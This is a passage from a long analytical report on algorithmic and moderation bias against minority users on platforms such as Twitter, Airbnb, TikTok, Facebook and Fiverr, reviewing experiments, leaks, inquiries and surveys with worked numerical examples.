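Platforms can test their own systems far better than outsiders can, and Twitter published one such test in 2021. When a photograph was too large for the feed, Twitter's software cropped it around the point where it predicted people would look first. In 2020, users posted tall images with a Black face at one end and a white face at the other, and complained that the preview kept showing the white face.

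Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, who worked at Twitter, tested the company's image-cropping model in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They paired photographs of people from different groups and recorded which person the model selected. An unbiased model would select each group half the time. The table shows how far the results differed from that.

| Comparison | Group the model favoured | Departure from an even split |
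|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 8% |
| Black and white people | White people | 4% |
| Black and white women | White women | 7% |
| Black and white men | White men | 2% |

The model was biased against Black people, though less than the users' examples suggested, and the bias mostly affected women. Because the model favoured women overall, a test by gender alone would have hidden the disadvantage for Black women, and a test by race alone would have understated it. The researchers also noted that when an image is cropped around its single highest-scoring point, a tiny difference in scores can determine whether a person is shown or left out.

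Twitter responded by showing most photographs in full on its mobile apps, which left the choice of crop to users. The test is now dated, but its design is still useful because the researchers knew which model they were testing and could run it as often as they liked, without fake accounts or an audience whose reactions might affect the result.

### Creators' ethnicity, sexuality and disability

Many minority creators believe that platforms suppress their posts, but few experiments have varied a creator's ethnicity, sexuality or disability and measured the effect on ranking. One reason is ethical. Morosini and colleagues' agents never posted, which kept their effect on real users small, and the researchers say that letting agents post would require much closer oversight. Differences in reach would also be hard to detect between new accounts, which have no followers and reach almost nobody.

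The closest experiment measured users' choices rather than the algorithm's output. The Journalist's Resource article *Economists studied racial discrimination in LinkedIn job networking. Here's what they found* describes a study with more than 400 fictitious LinkedIn profiles. Users accepted connection requests from Black men at a rate 13% lower than requests from white men. LinkedIn uses a person's network as one of its ranking signals, so this discrimination by users could also reduce Black men's reach, but the experiment did not test that.

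Ethnicity would be the easiest of the three to test. Morosini and colleagues signalled gender through the display name alone, and researchers could signal ethnicity the same way, at least to test whether a viewer's feed changes. Names rarely reveal sexuality or disability. Creators usually disclose these in a profile or a post, so an experiment has to change the text, and the platform may then respond to the topic rather than the person. Researchers could reduce this problem by disclosing the trait only in the profile and keeping the posts identical, or by comparing the disclosure with another of similar length, such as a mention of a hobby.

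## Platform records, leaks and official inquiries

Experiments can isolate a single cause, but most are short and use small audiences or invented users. Records from working platforms cover real people with money or standing at stake, sometimes over years. They lack random assignment, however, so if hosts who adopt a pricing tool earn more afterwards, the tool may have helped them, or the most ambitious hosts may have been the ones who adopted it.

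The Brennan Center for Justice's *Double Standards in Social Media Content Moderation* (2021) points out that almost everything outsiders know about moderation comes from what companies choose to share. Leaked documents are an exception, and they can show what a company wanted or knew, which is rarely clear from figures on outcomes.

### Posts about experiences of racism

*Won't you be my neighbor?* (Lee, 2023), a psychology thesis, used millions of posts from neighbourhood-based social media to study what happens when people describe racial discrimination where they live. Both algorithms and people censored these posts more than posts about bad experiences unrelated to race. The comparison matters because moderation may be harsher on unhappy posts in general.

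Lee and twelve co-authors published the main study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. They ran real posts through five widely used moderation models, including what were then the newest language models, and the models disproportionately flagged posts recounting racism as toxic. A flag does not mean that the platform removed the post. The comparison also did not hold wording constant, so part of the difference may come from writers who quoted the insults they had heard, though removing such posts would still be over-moderation.

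Human users disproportionately flagged these posts too, which may matter more on a neighbourhood network such as Nextdoor. There, neighbours or automated systems report a post, volunteer moderators who live nearby vote on it, and the platform acts once they reach a consensus. A small difference in how readily people report posts can have a large effect. If each of 200 readers has a 0.5% chance of reporting an ordinary complaint and a 1% chance of reporting a complaint about racism, the chance of at least one report is 63% for the first and 87% for the second.

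Nextdoor sends reports of discrimination to its own staff, but a neighbour may report a post about racism as uncivil rather than discriminatory. A woman in Oakland told BuzzFeed News that volunteer moderators had flagged her comment under the civility rule within hours. She said that anyone who calls out racism there will be reported. Her account alone cannot establish a pattern, but it fits the one in Lee's data.

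Who judges posts also affects who is protected from them. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) examined how demand for moderation varies with race, gender and sexuality in a dataset of 16,221 people in the United States, then simulated what happens when some groups have little say in removal decisions. In the simulation, protection from posts that people perceive as toxic was unequal. The simulation does not reproduce any company's system, and the people in the dataset were not professional moderators applying a company's rules.

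In a follow-up experiment, Lee and the co-authors found that witnessing the suppression of such a post worsened Black Americans' view of the community and their place in it, so the harm can reach people who never posted. The researchers also reworded the guidelines people consult when deciding what to flag, which Lee's thesis presents as a way to encourage empathy. With the new wording, people across the political spectrum silenced these posts less often. The rewording would not change the scores of a classifier trained on old labels, but a platform could give similar wording to a language model that moderates from a written policy.

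### Reviews and search rank on freelance sites

Marketplace software can use customers' judgements to rank sellers. For *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces* (2017), Hannák, Wagner and colleagues collected about 13,500 worker profiles in late 2015. They took every profile on TaskRabbit, which offers household jobs in American cities, and a sample from Fiverr, which sells online services worldwide. Paid raters judged each person's race and gender from the profile picture, as a customer might.

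The clearest racial gap was in the number of reviews on Fiverr:

| Profile picture on Fiverr | Mean reviews | Median reviews | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| White person | 104 | 6 | 3.3 |
| Asian person | 101 | 8 | 3.3 |
| Black person | 65 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Something other than a person | 94 | 10 | 3.6 |
| No picture | 18 | 0 | 1.7 |

Black workers on Fiverr had 38% fewer reviews than white workers, after controlling for features such as response time and length of membership. The data do not include the number of jobs completed, so customers may have hired Black workers less often or reviewed them less often.

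The ratings are harder to interpret because the averages seem to count unrated workers as zero. Fiverr's scale runs from 1 to 5, yet workers without a picture had a median rating of 0. Part of the racial gap in ratings may therefore reflect that fewer people reviewed Black workers. The paper's summary also says that Asian workers received higher ratings, but its regression shows that they received lower ratings than white workers.

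On TaskRabbit, Black workers' ratings were significantly lower after controls, but the averages were 0.97 and 0.98 out of 1. The difference in search results was clearer. Mic's *Data shows race and sex bias is costly for gig economy workers* reports that white men appeared on average in position 6.5 out of 15, and Black men in position 7.4. By the exposure formula introduced earlier, a worker at position 7.4 would get about 5% less attention than one at 6.5. But Black women tended to rank higher than white women, and which groups ranked lower varied by city. On Fiverr, search rank was unrelated to race or gender.

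Hannák and colleagues think it unlikely that TaskRabbit designed its search to disadvantage anyone. They suggest that the algorithm responded to biased ratings, reviews or clicks from customers. Their regression controls for ratings and reviews, so it would miss any disadvantage caused by bias in either. The same workers also appeared in many searches, and if the regression treated each appearance as separate evidence, it overstated how certain the differences were. The study shows a disparity on TaskRabbit in 2015 but does not identify its cause.

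A site's design can limit the information customers could use to discriminate. NBER's *Designing Online Information Environments* identifies the choice of what information to show customers as one of the main influences on racial discrimination online. On Fiverr, 41% of workers had no picture of a person, and those who used some other image did about as well as white workers. TaskRabbit workers had less choice about whether customers saw them, since they would usually meet in person.

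### Airbnb's pricing tool

In 2015, Airbnb introduced Smart Pricing, a free tool that automatically sets a host's nightly price. Because some hosts adopted it and others did not, Zhang, Mehta and colleagues treated its introduction as a natural experiment in *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (2021). Adopters' prices fell by 5.7% on average while their daily revenue rose by 8.6%, which implies that they rented out roughly 15% more nights.

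Before Airbnb's pricing tool existed, white hosts earned $12.16 a day more than Black hosts, according to INFORMS's *New Research Finds Algorithm Meant to Eliminate Racial Disparities in Airbnb Revenue* (2021). The Rotman School of Management reports that adopting the tool raised Black hosts' revenue by $13.92 a day and white hosts' by $5.22. That would cut the gap among adopters by $8.70, or about 71%, to $3.46. One of the researchers, writing for the Rotman School, suggests that Black hosts may have gained more because they had less access to the education and other resources that help hosts find the best price.

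But Black hosts were 41% less likely to adopt the tool. Tech Brew (2021) reports that nobody knows why. Between July 2015 and August 2017, the gap among all hosts grew by 20%.

A tool can help everyone who uses it and still widen the gap between two groups if the group that gains more per user adopts it much less. If 50% of white hosts and 15% of Black hosts adopted Smart Pricing, the average gain would be 0.5 × $5.22 = $2.61 across all white hosts and 0.15 × $13.92 = $2.09 across all Black hosts. The gap would grow by 52 cents.

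Black hosts were actually 41% less likely than white hosts to adopt the tool, which is too small a difference to widen the gap at these gains per adopter. If 50% of white hosts had adopted it, for example, 29.5% of Black hosts would have, Black hosts' average gain would have been $4.11, and the gap would have narrowed. Black hosts would have to be over 62% less likely to adopt before the gap widened, whatever the white adoption rate. Low adoption wasted much of the tool's benefit, but on these figures it cannot by itself explain why the gap grew. Hosts who did not adopt, who were disproportionately Black, may have lost guests to neighbours who had cut their prices, or something else in the market may have changed over those two years.

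The tool ignored race when it recommended prices, which INFORMS describes as a possible disadvantage for Black hosts. Suppose a white host's flat is booked on 50% of nights at $100 and 60% at $80, so $100 earns more ($50 a night, compared with $48). Some guests avoid Black hosts, so an identical flat with a Black host is booked on 35% of nights at $100 and 50% at $80, and $80 earns more ($40, compared with $35). Software that learns mostly from white hosts will recommend $100 to both. Recommending $80 to the Black host would raise that host's income, but the host would then be charging less because some guests are prejudiced.

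Nothing here suggests that Airbnb wanted the gap to grow. An Airbnb spokesperson told Tech Brew that the company had created Smart Pricing partly to reduce differences in earnings between Black and white hosts. Airbnb responded to the study by saying that the number of active US listings using the tool had risen by more than 50% in three years, but that figure does not show whether Black hosts had caught up.

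Airbnb's published measurements mostly concern guests. According to Inman (2016), an internal study that year broadly confirmed that minorities had more trouble booking. In a December 2022 progress report, Airbnb put the success rate of US booking attempts in 2021 at 94.1% for guests perceived as white and 91.4% for those perceived as Black. The corresponding failure rates are 5.9% and 8.6%, so an attempt by a guest perceived as Black was almost one and a half times as likely to fail.

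### TikTok's rules for "vulnerable" users

In December 2019 the German news site Netzpolitik published details of TikTok rules requiring moderators to limit the reach of people they considered likely targets of bullying. The examples included people with autism, Down syndrome or facial disfigurement. Moderators could restrict such a person's videos to the country where they were uploaded. Some users' videos were kept out of the main recommendation feed once they reached between 6,000 and 10,000 views. Netzpolitik also saw a list of accounts marked for special treatment, which included disabled, fat and LGBTQ users.

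These rules are proof that TikTok meant to reduce certain people's audiences because of who they were. The stated motive was to protect them. TikTok replied that the rules were an early, temporary response to bullying, that the approach was wrong, and that it had dropped them. The people affected had not asked for this protection and had no way of knowing about it, so a creator whose views stalled at 10,000 could easily have blamed the video.

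A second leak makes the explanation less convincing. In March 2020 The Intercept published instructions to keep videos out of the recommendation feed if they showed people with, among other traits, an "abnormal body shape" or facial deformities. The document's stated reason was that such videos would be less attractive to new users. TikTok again described the rules as a blunt attempt to prevent bullying and said they were no longer in use. Neither leak included figures on how many people lost reach or how much they lost. The leaks also provide little evidence about the service today, and since January 2026 a separate joint venture has been responsible for moderating TikTok in the United States.

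### Facebook's research on race

The leaks from Facebook, now Meta, concern how managers handled their own staff's findings. NBC News reported in July 2020 that Facebook researchers had tested proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts a year earlier. Under those rules, users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts than those whose activity suggested they were white. Employees said that managers told them to stop the research and not to share it with colleagues, and that Instagram then introduced a somewhat different version of the rules without letting them test it.

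Facebook did not deny stopping some of the work, but said that the method was flawed. The objection has some merit, since the researchers were guessing users' race from their behaviour, and the rules may penalise the same behaviour that suggests a user is Black. But this was a much better reason to improve the measurement than to stop measuring. The episode shows that managers knew of a possible racial disparity, but not that they wanted one.

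In November 2021, The Washington Post described documents about abuse that Facebook left in place. Facebook's hate-speech rules treated attacks on every race and gender alike, so contempt for men counted the same as contempt for Black people. In a company survey of more than 10,000 users, 55% of the material that people found most harmful targeted five groups: Black people, Muslims, Jews, LGBTQ people and people of more than one race. Yet about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal expressed contempt, disgust or similar feelings towards white people and men.

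Researchers proposed concentrating automated removal on the worst attacks. According to the Post, executives feared that conservatives would object to protecting some groups more than others, and adopted only part of the plan. In late 2020 Facebook made its software less aggressive in policing contempt for white people, men and Americans, but left the written rules unchanged. Senator Josh Hawley did object, according to Tech Policy Press, accusing the company of abandoning neutrality and embracing critical race theory. Facebook said that the research had helped it understand what its technology was missing, but that the full proposal would have reduced automated removal of some attacks on women and multiracial people.

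This is stronger evidence of knowledge than the Instagram case, because the company measured the mismatch and discussed a remedy, then rejected most of it. But it is not evidence that anyone wanted minorities to suffer more abuse. The executives seem to have accepted that result in order to have a rule they could defend as neutral.

In January 2025 Meta loosened its hate-speech rules, among other things allowing users to call people mentally ill because of their sexual orientation or gender identity. It also stopped using automated systems to look for less serious violations and now waits for someone to report them. Meta said its systems had made too many mistakes and censored too much. Reducing automation may well mean fewer wrongful removals of minority users' posts, but it leaves more abuse for its targets to find and report. It also makes moderation depend more on users' reports, which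 Lee and co-authors found to be biased against people who describe racism.

### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, advised Meta to commission a review. Meta hired the consultancy BSR, which examined internal data and published its report in September 2022.

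BSR found more over-moderation per user in Arabic than in Hebrew, and more under-moderation in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Another was that the company may have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. A third was a mistake by a contractor's employee, who copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, an armed group, and so blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques.

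BSR concluded that the bias was unintentional. Meta paid for the review, which is a reason for caution, but the conclusion fits the causes BSR described. An unintended gap can still reflect a company's priorities, since someone decided which languages would get a classifier first. Meta agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, said it would study six, and rejected one. It said its response was not an admission of the findings.

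From then on, Meta knew about the problem. It built a Hebrew classifier, but The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023, after the Hamas attack on Israel, that the company was not yet using it on Instagram comments because there was too little data. The Journal also reported that Meta normally hid comments when its software rated them at least 80% likely to break the rules, and had lowered this threshold to 40% for much of the Middle East and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories. At 25%, the software would hide even a comment it rated 70% likely to be harmless. Meta set the different thresholds deliberately and had reason to expect more wrongful removals of Palestinians' comments, but it said the measures were temporary and meant to curb a surge in hateful comments.

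### New York City and Tumblr

In December 2018 the blogging site Tumblr banned most nudity and sexual content and used image classifiers to find it. Many LGBTQ users had relied on the site, and some complained that the software also flagged harmless posts. That month, New York City's Commission on Human Rights opened an investigation into whether the ban discriminated against LGBTQ users.

In early 2022, the commission settled with Tumblr, which Automattic had bought after the ban. Tumblr agreed to improve its appeals process, train its moderators, review thousands of old cases and hire an expert to look for bias in its classifiers. The settlement is notable because a city used ordinary anti-discrimination law to get a social network to examine its algorithms, without waiting for a law about AI. But it is weak evidence of bias, because no court tested the allegation and companies settle for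 many reasons. It doesn't prove intent or the size of any disparity.

Even a perfectly accurate classifier would not have resolved the whole complaint, because a ban on sexual material does more harm to a community that uses a site to discuss and depict sexuality. Tumblr relaxed the ban later in 2022, allowing nudity again but still prohibiting images of explicit sexual acts.

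## Surveys and interviews with minority users

Complaints about Tumblr and about Facebook's handling of Arabic posts led to official inquiries, but most users' complaints never lead to one. Surveys and interviews collect complaints more systematically, and can also reach people whom software tests and company records tend to miss, such as disabled users and people who have stopped posting.

### Who reports losing posts

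Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed 909 adults in the United States in autumn 2020 for *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021). They asked whether a site had taken down any of the participants' posts, or their account, in the past year for reasons the participants disagreed with. They recruited people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and deliberately included many people of colour, LGBTQ people and conservatives.

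Among transgender participants, 46% had had a post removed, compared with 26% of cisgender participants (those who are not transgender). The figure was 34% for conservatives and 25% for political moderates. Black and white participants showed no statistically significant difference in post removals, but 16% of Black participants had had an account removed, compared with 10% of white participants. Transgender people and conservatives were also more likely to have had an account removed. Asian and Latino participants, and gay, lesbian and bisexual people who were not transgender, did not report significantly higher rates of post or account removal.

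In a second survey, Haimson and colleagues asked people who had lost a post or an account to describe what happened. They analysed 207 answers from people in the three groups with higher rates. The table shows the percentage of each group who described losing each kind of post. Some people belonged to more than one group.

| Kind of post | Conservative (70 people) | Transgender (66) | Black (100) |
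|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly false information | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Adult material that broke the rules | 14 | 5 | 11 |
| Removed as adult despite following the rules | 3 | 21 | 8 |
| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men or white people | 1 | 15 | 7 |
| Racism or racial justice | 1 | 6 | 11 |

Facebook removed one transgender participant's link to a blog about genital surgery, although its rules explicitly allowed nudity in that context. A Black participant said Facebook had removed a post against racism as hate speech because it mentioned white people negatively. Haimson and colleagues conclude that the posts removed from conservatives mostly broke the rules, while those removed from transgender and Black users mostly followed the rules or fell into a grey area.

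The evidence for this is stronger for transgender users than for Black users. Only 11 of the 100 Black participants described losing a post about racism, and just as many described losing adult material that broke the rules. The researchers never saw the posts, so they compared people's descriptions with each site's policies. Their question also left out removals that people accepted, so a group that objects more readily would report more removals. Participants attributed about 23% of removals to other users acting as moderators, so the platform's software was not always responsible.

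Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, surveyed 627 people in the UK who had posted on TikTok, also through Prolific. They asked separately about removal, which TikTok usually explains to the user, and suppression, which users have to infer. Of the white respondents, 12% reported removal and 13% suppression, compared with 11% and 20% of Black respondents and 13% and 20% of Asian respondents.

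TikTok may limit the reach of Black and Asian users' posts rather than remove them, or these users may be quicker to suspect that it does. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also listed getting very few views as an example of possible suppression, so some respondents may have counted videos that were just unpopular.

In a statistical model that also included other aspects of identity, disabled respondents had about 2.3 times the odds of reporting removal and 2.7 times the odds of reporting suppression, compared with other respondents. The difference remained when Ungless and colleagues compared only people who had posted on sensitive topics. Transgender respondents did not report significantly more removals, but there were only 20 of them, too few to cast much doubt on the American result.

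Minority users do not necessarily want less moderation. *Whose Judgments Count?* asked people in the United States to judge the same comments, and found that Asian, Black and Hispanic participants were all more likely than white participants to ask for a comment's removal. The estimated probability was 39% for Asian participants and 35% for Black participants. Minority users seem to object to which posts platforms remove, rather than to removal itself.

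### Folk theories

People who cannot see how a system works form their own explanations of what it does, which researchers call folk theories. The name refers to how people arrive at these explanations, so a folk theory can be correct.

The best-known example is *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* (Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021), based on interviews with 15 TikTok users in the United States. Participants believed that TikTok's algorithm suppresses posts related to certain races, body types, disabilities, social classes, LGBTQ identities and political causes. The researchers named this the Identity Strainer Theory, because users see the algorithm as a sieve that holds some identities back. They call the advantage of those it lets through "algorithmic privilege". In *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?*, another interview study, Black femme creators complained that TikTok pushes them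 into stereotyped roles, a harm that can affect even creators who get plenty of views.

Many folk theories concern shadowbanning, in which a platform reduces the reach of a user's posts without telling the user. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a representative US survey of how people who thought they had been shadowbanned reached that conclusion. Most often, they had noticed a drop in likes, comments or similar figures (44%) or checked from a second account whether a post was visible (42%). Neither method is conclusive, because interest in a topic may have faded and a personalised feed may show a second account different posts anyway.

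People also adopt folk theories from one another. Non-binary respondents to the TikTok survey were more convinced than men that the algorithm censors posts about social justice, yet none of them reported having such a post removed. Ungless and colleagues suggest that people form these beliefs partly from other users' stories and from what they do or don't see in their feeds. The belief may still be right, but the number of people who hold it may overstate how many have observed censorship themselves.

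#### How beliefs change behaviour

*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes research on how users adapt. Some replace words they think software will penalise, a practice known as algospeak. Others avoid liking certain posts, open a new account after a suspected shadowban, or leave the platform.

Whether people know that a platform has acted against them seems to matter a great deal to how they behave afterwards. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) discusses an earlier study of Facebook comments that broke the rules to varying degrees. When Facebook removed a comment and notified the commenter, that person became less likely to post similar ones. Hiding a comment without notice had no significant effect. Someone notified of a wrongful removal could therefore learn to avoid a harmless subject, and someone who believes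 a false rumour of shadowbanning might do the same though the platform had done nothing.

### Harms that audits had not looked for

Interviewees can raise problems that researchers didn't think to ask about. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *I Got Flagged for Supposed Bullying*, set out to learn how blind and low-vision people use TikTok for company, entertainment and learning. They found participants on TikTok by searching for people who had disclosed a visual impairment, following them and commenting on their videos. Several of the first interviewees brought up moderation unprompted, so the researchers added questions about it. Over a year they interviewed 60 people, 20 of whom described being moderated.

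Twelve of the 20 participants described problems with automated moderation. One often filmed herself with her face near the top of the screen. When she wore a strapless dress, TikTok flagged the video under its child safety rules, apparently mistaking her for a naked child. TikTok's tools had not warned her in a way she could use that she was badly framed.

Another woman posted a video about her father's abuse, with captions that quoted him. TikTok immediately removed it for hate speech. She posted it again without captions, and it stayed up. This is much better evidence than a fall in views, because she changed only the captions and the result changed immediately. But a friend with a hearing impairment could no longer follow the video, so the woman had to explain it to her in messages.

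Fifteen of the 20 blind TikTok users described problems that began with other people or with what they saw as bias by TikTok. Sighted users mocked them, sometimes with questions just polite enough to stay within the rules. When the blind users replied angrily, TikTok removed their replies or banned them and left the mocking comments up. A classifier that judges each comment separately could apply the rules correctly to both and still penalize the person being harassed.

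The participants' accounts of shadowbanning are weaker evidence. One woman got far more views when she talked than when she danced and concluded that TikTok did not want to show a blind person, but her viewers may have preferred the talking.

The researchers added the questions partway through and recruited only people who were active on TikTok, so the figure of 20 out of 60 is not a rate of moderation among blind users. It does show that these problems exist. The platform audits reviewed earlier could not have shown this, because none of them examined disability. Sharevski and Zeidieh (2025) interviewed 13 blind or low-vision users for *I Don’t Think TikTok Really Cares About the Truth* and found that TikTok's warning labels on misleading videos were inaccessible to them in 93% of cases. An audit that checked only whether TikTok had labelled a video would count these inaccessible labels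 as successes.

### When people stop posting

Dalits, whom Indian society formerly called "untouchables", number just over 200 million. *You Belong to Gutters, Not Facebook or Twitter* (Attri, Glozer and colleagues, 2026) uses interviews, focus groups, observation and documents to examine how Dalit users record their history online. It describes three forms of exclusion. Dalits are "unseen" when algorithms and other users keep their posts and history out of view. They are "unheard" when a platform's rules and reporting systems fail to protect them from abuse or deal with their complaints. They are "unspoken" when constant abuse silences them.

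Interviews are good evidence of why people stopped posting and whether anyone answered their complaints, but poor evidence that an algorithm hid a post, which interviewees cannot observe. According to the University of Bath, where three of the four researchers work, greater visibility often brought Dalit users more harassment. Showing their posts to more people without protecting them better from abuse could therefore make things worse for them.

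Some Dalits have responded by building their own archives and online communities. Attri warns that this may reinforce their exclusion, presumably because fewer outsiders will see what they publish there. *Mod-Guide* (Das, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes research finding that members of religious minorities in Bangladesh have kept quiet online or hidden their identity for fear of isolation.

Minority users who stop posting lose an audience, contacts and sometimes income. Their absence also distorts later measurements. If half of 100 minority creators get 1,000 views per post, the other half get 400, and everyone else on the platform gets 1,000, the minority average is 700, a gap of 300. If 30 of the creators with 400 views then stop posting, the average for those who remain rises to 829 and the gap shrinks to 171, although nobody's reach has improved.

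Changes in wording can distort training data in a similar way. If 100 of 1,000 posts containing the word "lesbian" are abusive, and lesbian users' wariness of the word then removes half of the harmless posts, the abusive share rises from 10% to 18%. A classifier trained on the remaining posts is more likely to treat the word as a sign of hate, which makes the users' original fear more justified.

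Surveys made up mostly of current users also include few people who have left a platform. Only about 3% of respondents to the TikTok survey had stopped using the app, and just one of them gave too much moderation as a reason, so the survey is only weak evidence that moderation rarely drives people away.

### Checking what users report

Users' suspicions have sometimes proved correct. Leaked rules showed that TikTok had limited the reach of disabled people, and the review that Meta commissioned found that the company had over-moderated Arabic posts. Twitter's own test confirmed that its image crops were racially biased, as users had complained.

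Other tests have not supported users' suspicions. The experiment with language-model agents on X found no significant average effects, though it did not vary race. Ibrahim and Girmay cite a study that repeatedly tested about 25,000 American Twitter accounts and found that shadowbans were rare and mostly affected accounts that looked like bots.

Ibrahim and Girmay tested the claim that TikTok suppresses one side of political disputes. In April 2026 they recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts. When they gave each account a single value, they found no difference in reach between the two sides. When they treated all 556,946 readings as separate evidence, one side had significantly less reach, and the probability that chance alone would produce such a gap was less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. But that is about 8,300 readings per account on average, and successive readings of one video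 are bound to be similar.

The side that seemed to be suppressed also had larger accounts, and the researchers measured reach as views per 1,000 followers. An account with 10,000 followers and 5,000 views scores 500, while one with a million followers and 200,000 views scores 200. Creators who compare their reach with a smaller rival's can also easily mistake the effect of account size for suppression.

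This result is evidence against large differences in reach between the two sides on Donald Trump and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the topics with enough videos. The study could have missed small effects or the suppression of individual posts, and it did not select accounts by their owners' race, sexuality or disability. On the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the apparently suppressed side also posted mostly in Arabic, which makes it harder to separate the effect of political views from that of language. But if TikTok served Arabic posts poorly, Arabic speakers would be at a disadvantage whatever their politics.

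Defenders of self-reports reply that platforms leave researchers little other evidence. Companies commonly show borderline posts to fewer people without telling the author, and have often denied shadowbanning. Haimson and colleagues relied on surveys because outsiders cannot see moderation records. Thach, Mayworm and colleagues could not see them either, so for *(In)visible moderation* (2024) they instead observed moderation in a Reddit community for transgender men and in two categories of live video on Twitch. Platforms' secrecy is a good reason to collect and investigate users' reports, but it is not evidence that a particular report is true.

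Ungless and colleagues encourage researchers to focus on users' beliefs about suppression rather than on whether those beliefs are true, since feeling suppressed is harmful in itself. This makes sense for a study of self-censorship, but the remedy depends on whether the belief is true. If TikTok is unfairly limiting a creator's reach, it should stop. If viewers have lost interest, changing the algorithm may achieve little, but showing the creator why views fell might at least correct the belief.

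Reports of removed posts are easier to check because users can often recover the text, whereas checking is rarely possible when a user's only evidence is a fall in views. For *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), researchers invited Arab Facebook users in May 2021 to submit posts that Facebook had deleted, with instructions for extracting them, and received 588 responses in two weeks. Other people could then judge each post against Facebook's rules. The responses cannot show how often Facebook deleted Arabic posts, because the researchers invited only people who had lost some, during a campaign to give the app bad ratings.

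## What causes the disparities

When researchers confirm that a group's posts reach fewer people, the gap could still have several causes, and fixing one may not fix the others. Suppose a Black woman in the United States starts posting cooking videos.

When a Black cook posts videos, the platform may use her race directly if it has recorded or estimated it. Otherwise, her dialect, surname or location can act as a proxy. Moderation software trained on too few harmless posts in her dialect may flag her captions, and a written rule may ban a word that her community uses in a friendly way. Some viewers scroll past because she is Black, and others because they don't cook the kind of food she makes. She may have fewer followers than an equally good white cook, so each video starts with a smaller audience. She may also post less often, or about dishes that fewer people search for. How much these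 differences reduce her reach depends on what the platform optimizes for. If it ranks by predicted clicks, each skipped video lowers the next one's score, which brings her fewer viewers and followers and leaves later videos with an even smaller starting audience.

A recommender can still be biased by race after users' race is removed from its data. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems* (2023) uses a causal model to explain why. To predict ratings well, a recommender has to infer the hidden factors behind people's past ratings. If some of those factors reflect an unfair influence of race or gender, the system learns them along with people's legitimate tastes. A recommender that models past behaviour more accurately can therefore reproduce the unfairness more closely.

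Viewers' prejudice is hard to tell apart from their interests, but sometimes prejudice changes while little else does. For example, hostility towards Asian people rose during the COVID-19 pandemic. *The Evolution of Discrimination in Online Markets* found that Airbnb hosts with distinctively Asian names lost 20% of their guests relative to hosts with distinctively white names, which cost them $180 to $330 a month. The study rules out guests' preference for hosts of their own group as the main reason. A ranking system trained on those bookings could easily have moved those hosts' listings down the page.

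### Which steps count as bias

People who agree on the causes can still disagree about which of them are bias. On the narrowest view, only direct effects count, meaning differences in treatment that remain when everything else about two people is the same. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) also counts effects that pass through "redlining attributes", which can stand in for group membership, as a postcode can, and allows that other effects may be explainable. Which attributes belong in which category is a human judgment that can't be derived mathematically.

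Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, go further and count as discrimination any gap between equally qualified people, including gaps that result from discrimination elsewhere. Their example is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a US Supreme Court case about a company that required a high-school diploma for transfers between jobs. The company treated Black and white workers with the same schooling alike. But the diploma had no bearing on whether workers could do the job, and the rule excluded more Black workers who could, partly because of discrimination in schools. The court found the rule discriminatory.

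The definition of algorithmic bias used so far, the part of a disparity that a system produces or enlarges, falls between the two views.

| Route | Direct effects only | What the system produces or enlarges | Any gap between equally qualified people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use of group membership | Bias | Bias | Bias |
| Proxies | Not bias | Bias | Bias |
| Unequal training data | Not bias | Bias | Bias |
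| Viewers' prejudice | Not bias | The part that ranking adds | Bias |
| Viewers' differing interests | Not bias | The part that ranking adds | Depends on what "qualified" means |
| Fewer followers | Not bias | The part that the platform caused | Bias if discrimination caused it |
| Differences in what people post | Not bias | The part that the platform caused | Bias if discrimination caused them |
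| The platform's objective | Not bias | Bias if it widens the gap | Bias if it widens the gap |
| Written rules | Bias if they single out the group | Bias if they widen the gap | Bias if they have no bearing on quality |

Companies have an interest in which definition of fairness people use. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a framework that separates equal treatment by the AI from equitable product outcomes, and assigns the second to a separate strategy. This gives engineers a clear task, but it also lets an AI team truthfully report equal treatment while outcomes remain unequal. The argument over women posing as men on LinkedIn ended in roughly this way.

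### A one-point gap in clicks

Suppose 800 posts by majority creators and 200 by minority creators compete for 300 places in a feed. The two groups' posts are equally good, but viewers click on the majority's posts 5% of the time and on the minority's 4% of the time.

| Quality | Majority posts | Click rate | Minority posts | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 200 | 6% | 50 | 5% |
| Average | 400 | 5% | 100 | 4% |
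| Weak | 200 | 4% | 50 | 3% |

A feed with 300 places that shows only the posts with the highest predicted clicks first takes the 200 strong posts by majority creators. It fills the other 100 places from 450 posts with a 5% click rate, 400 by majority creators and 50 by minority creators. If the feed chooses among these at random, minority creators get about 11 places, over 80% fewer than the 60 they would get in proportion to their posts. If the software predicts clicks from each account's past click rates, it needs no record of anyone's group, and changing the label on a profile doesn't change the result.

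If 1,000 people see each post in the feed, about 3% of the feed's 17,000 clicks go to minority posts. If the feed had chosen its 300 posts at random, minority posts would have received 17%. Viewers' behaviour alone therefore reduces the minority's share from 20% to 17%, and ranking reduces it further to 3%.

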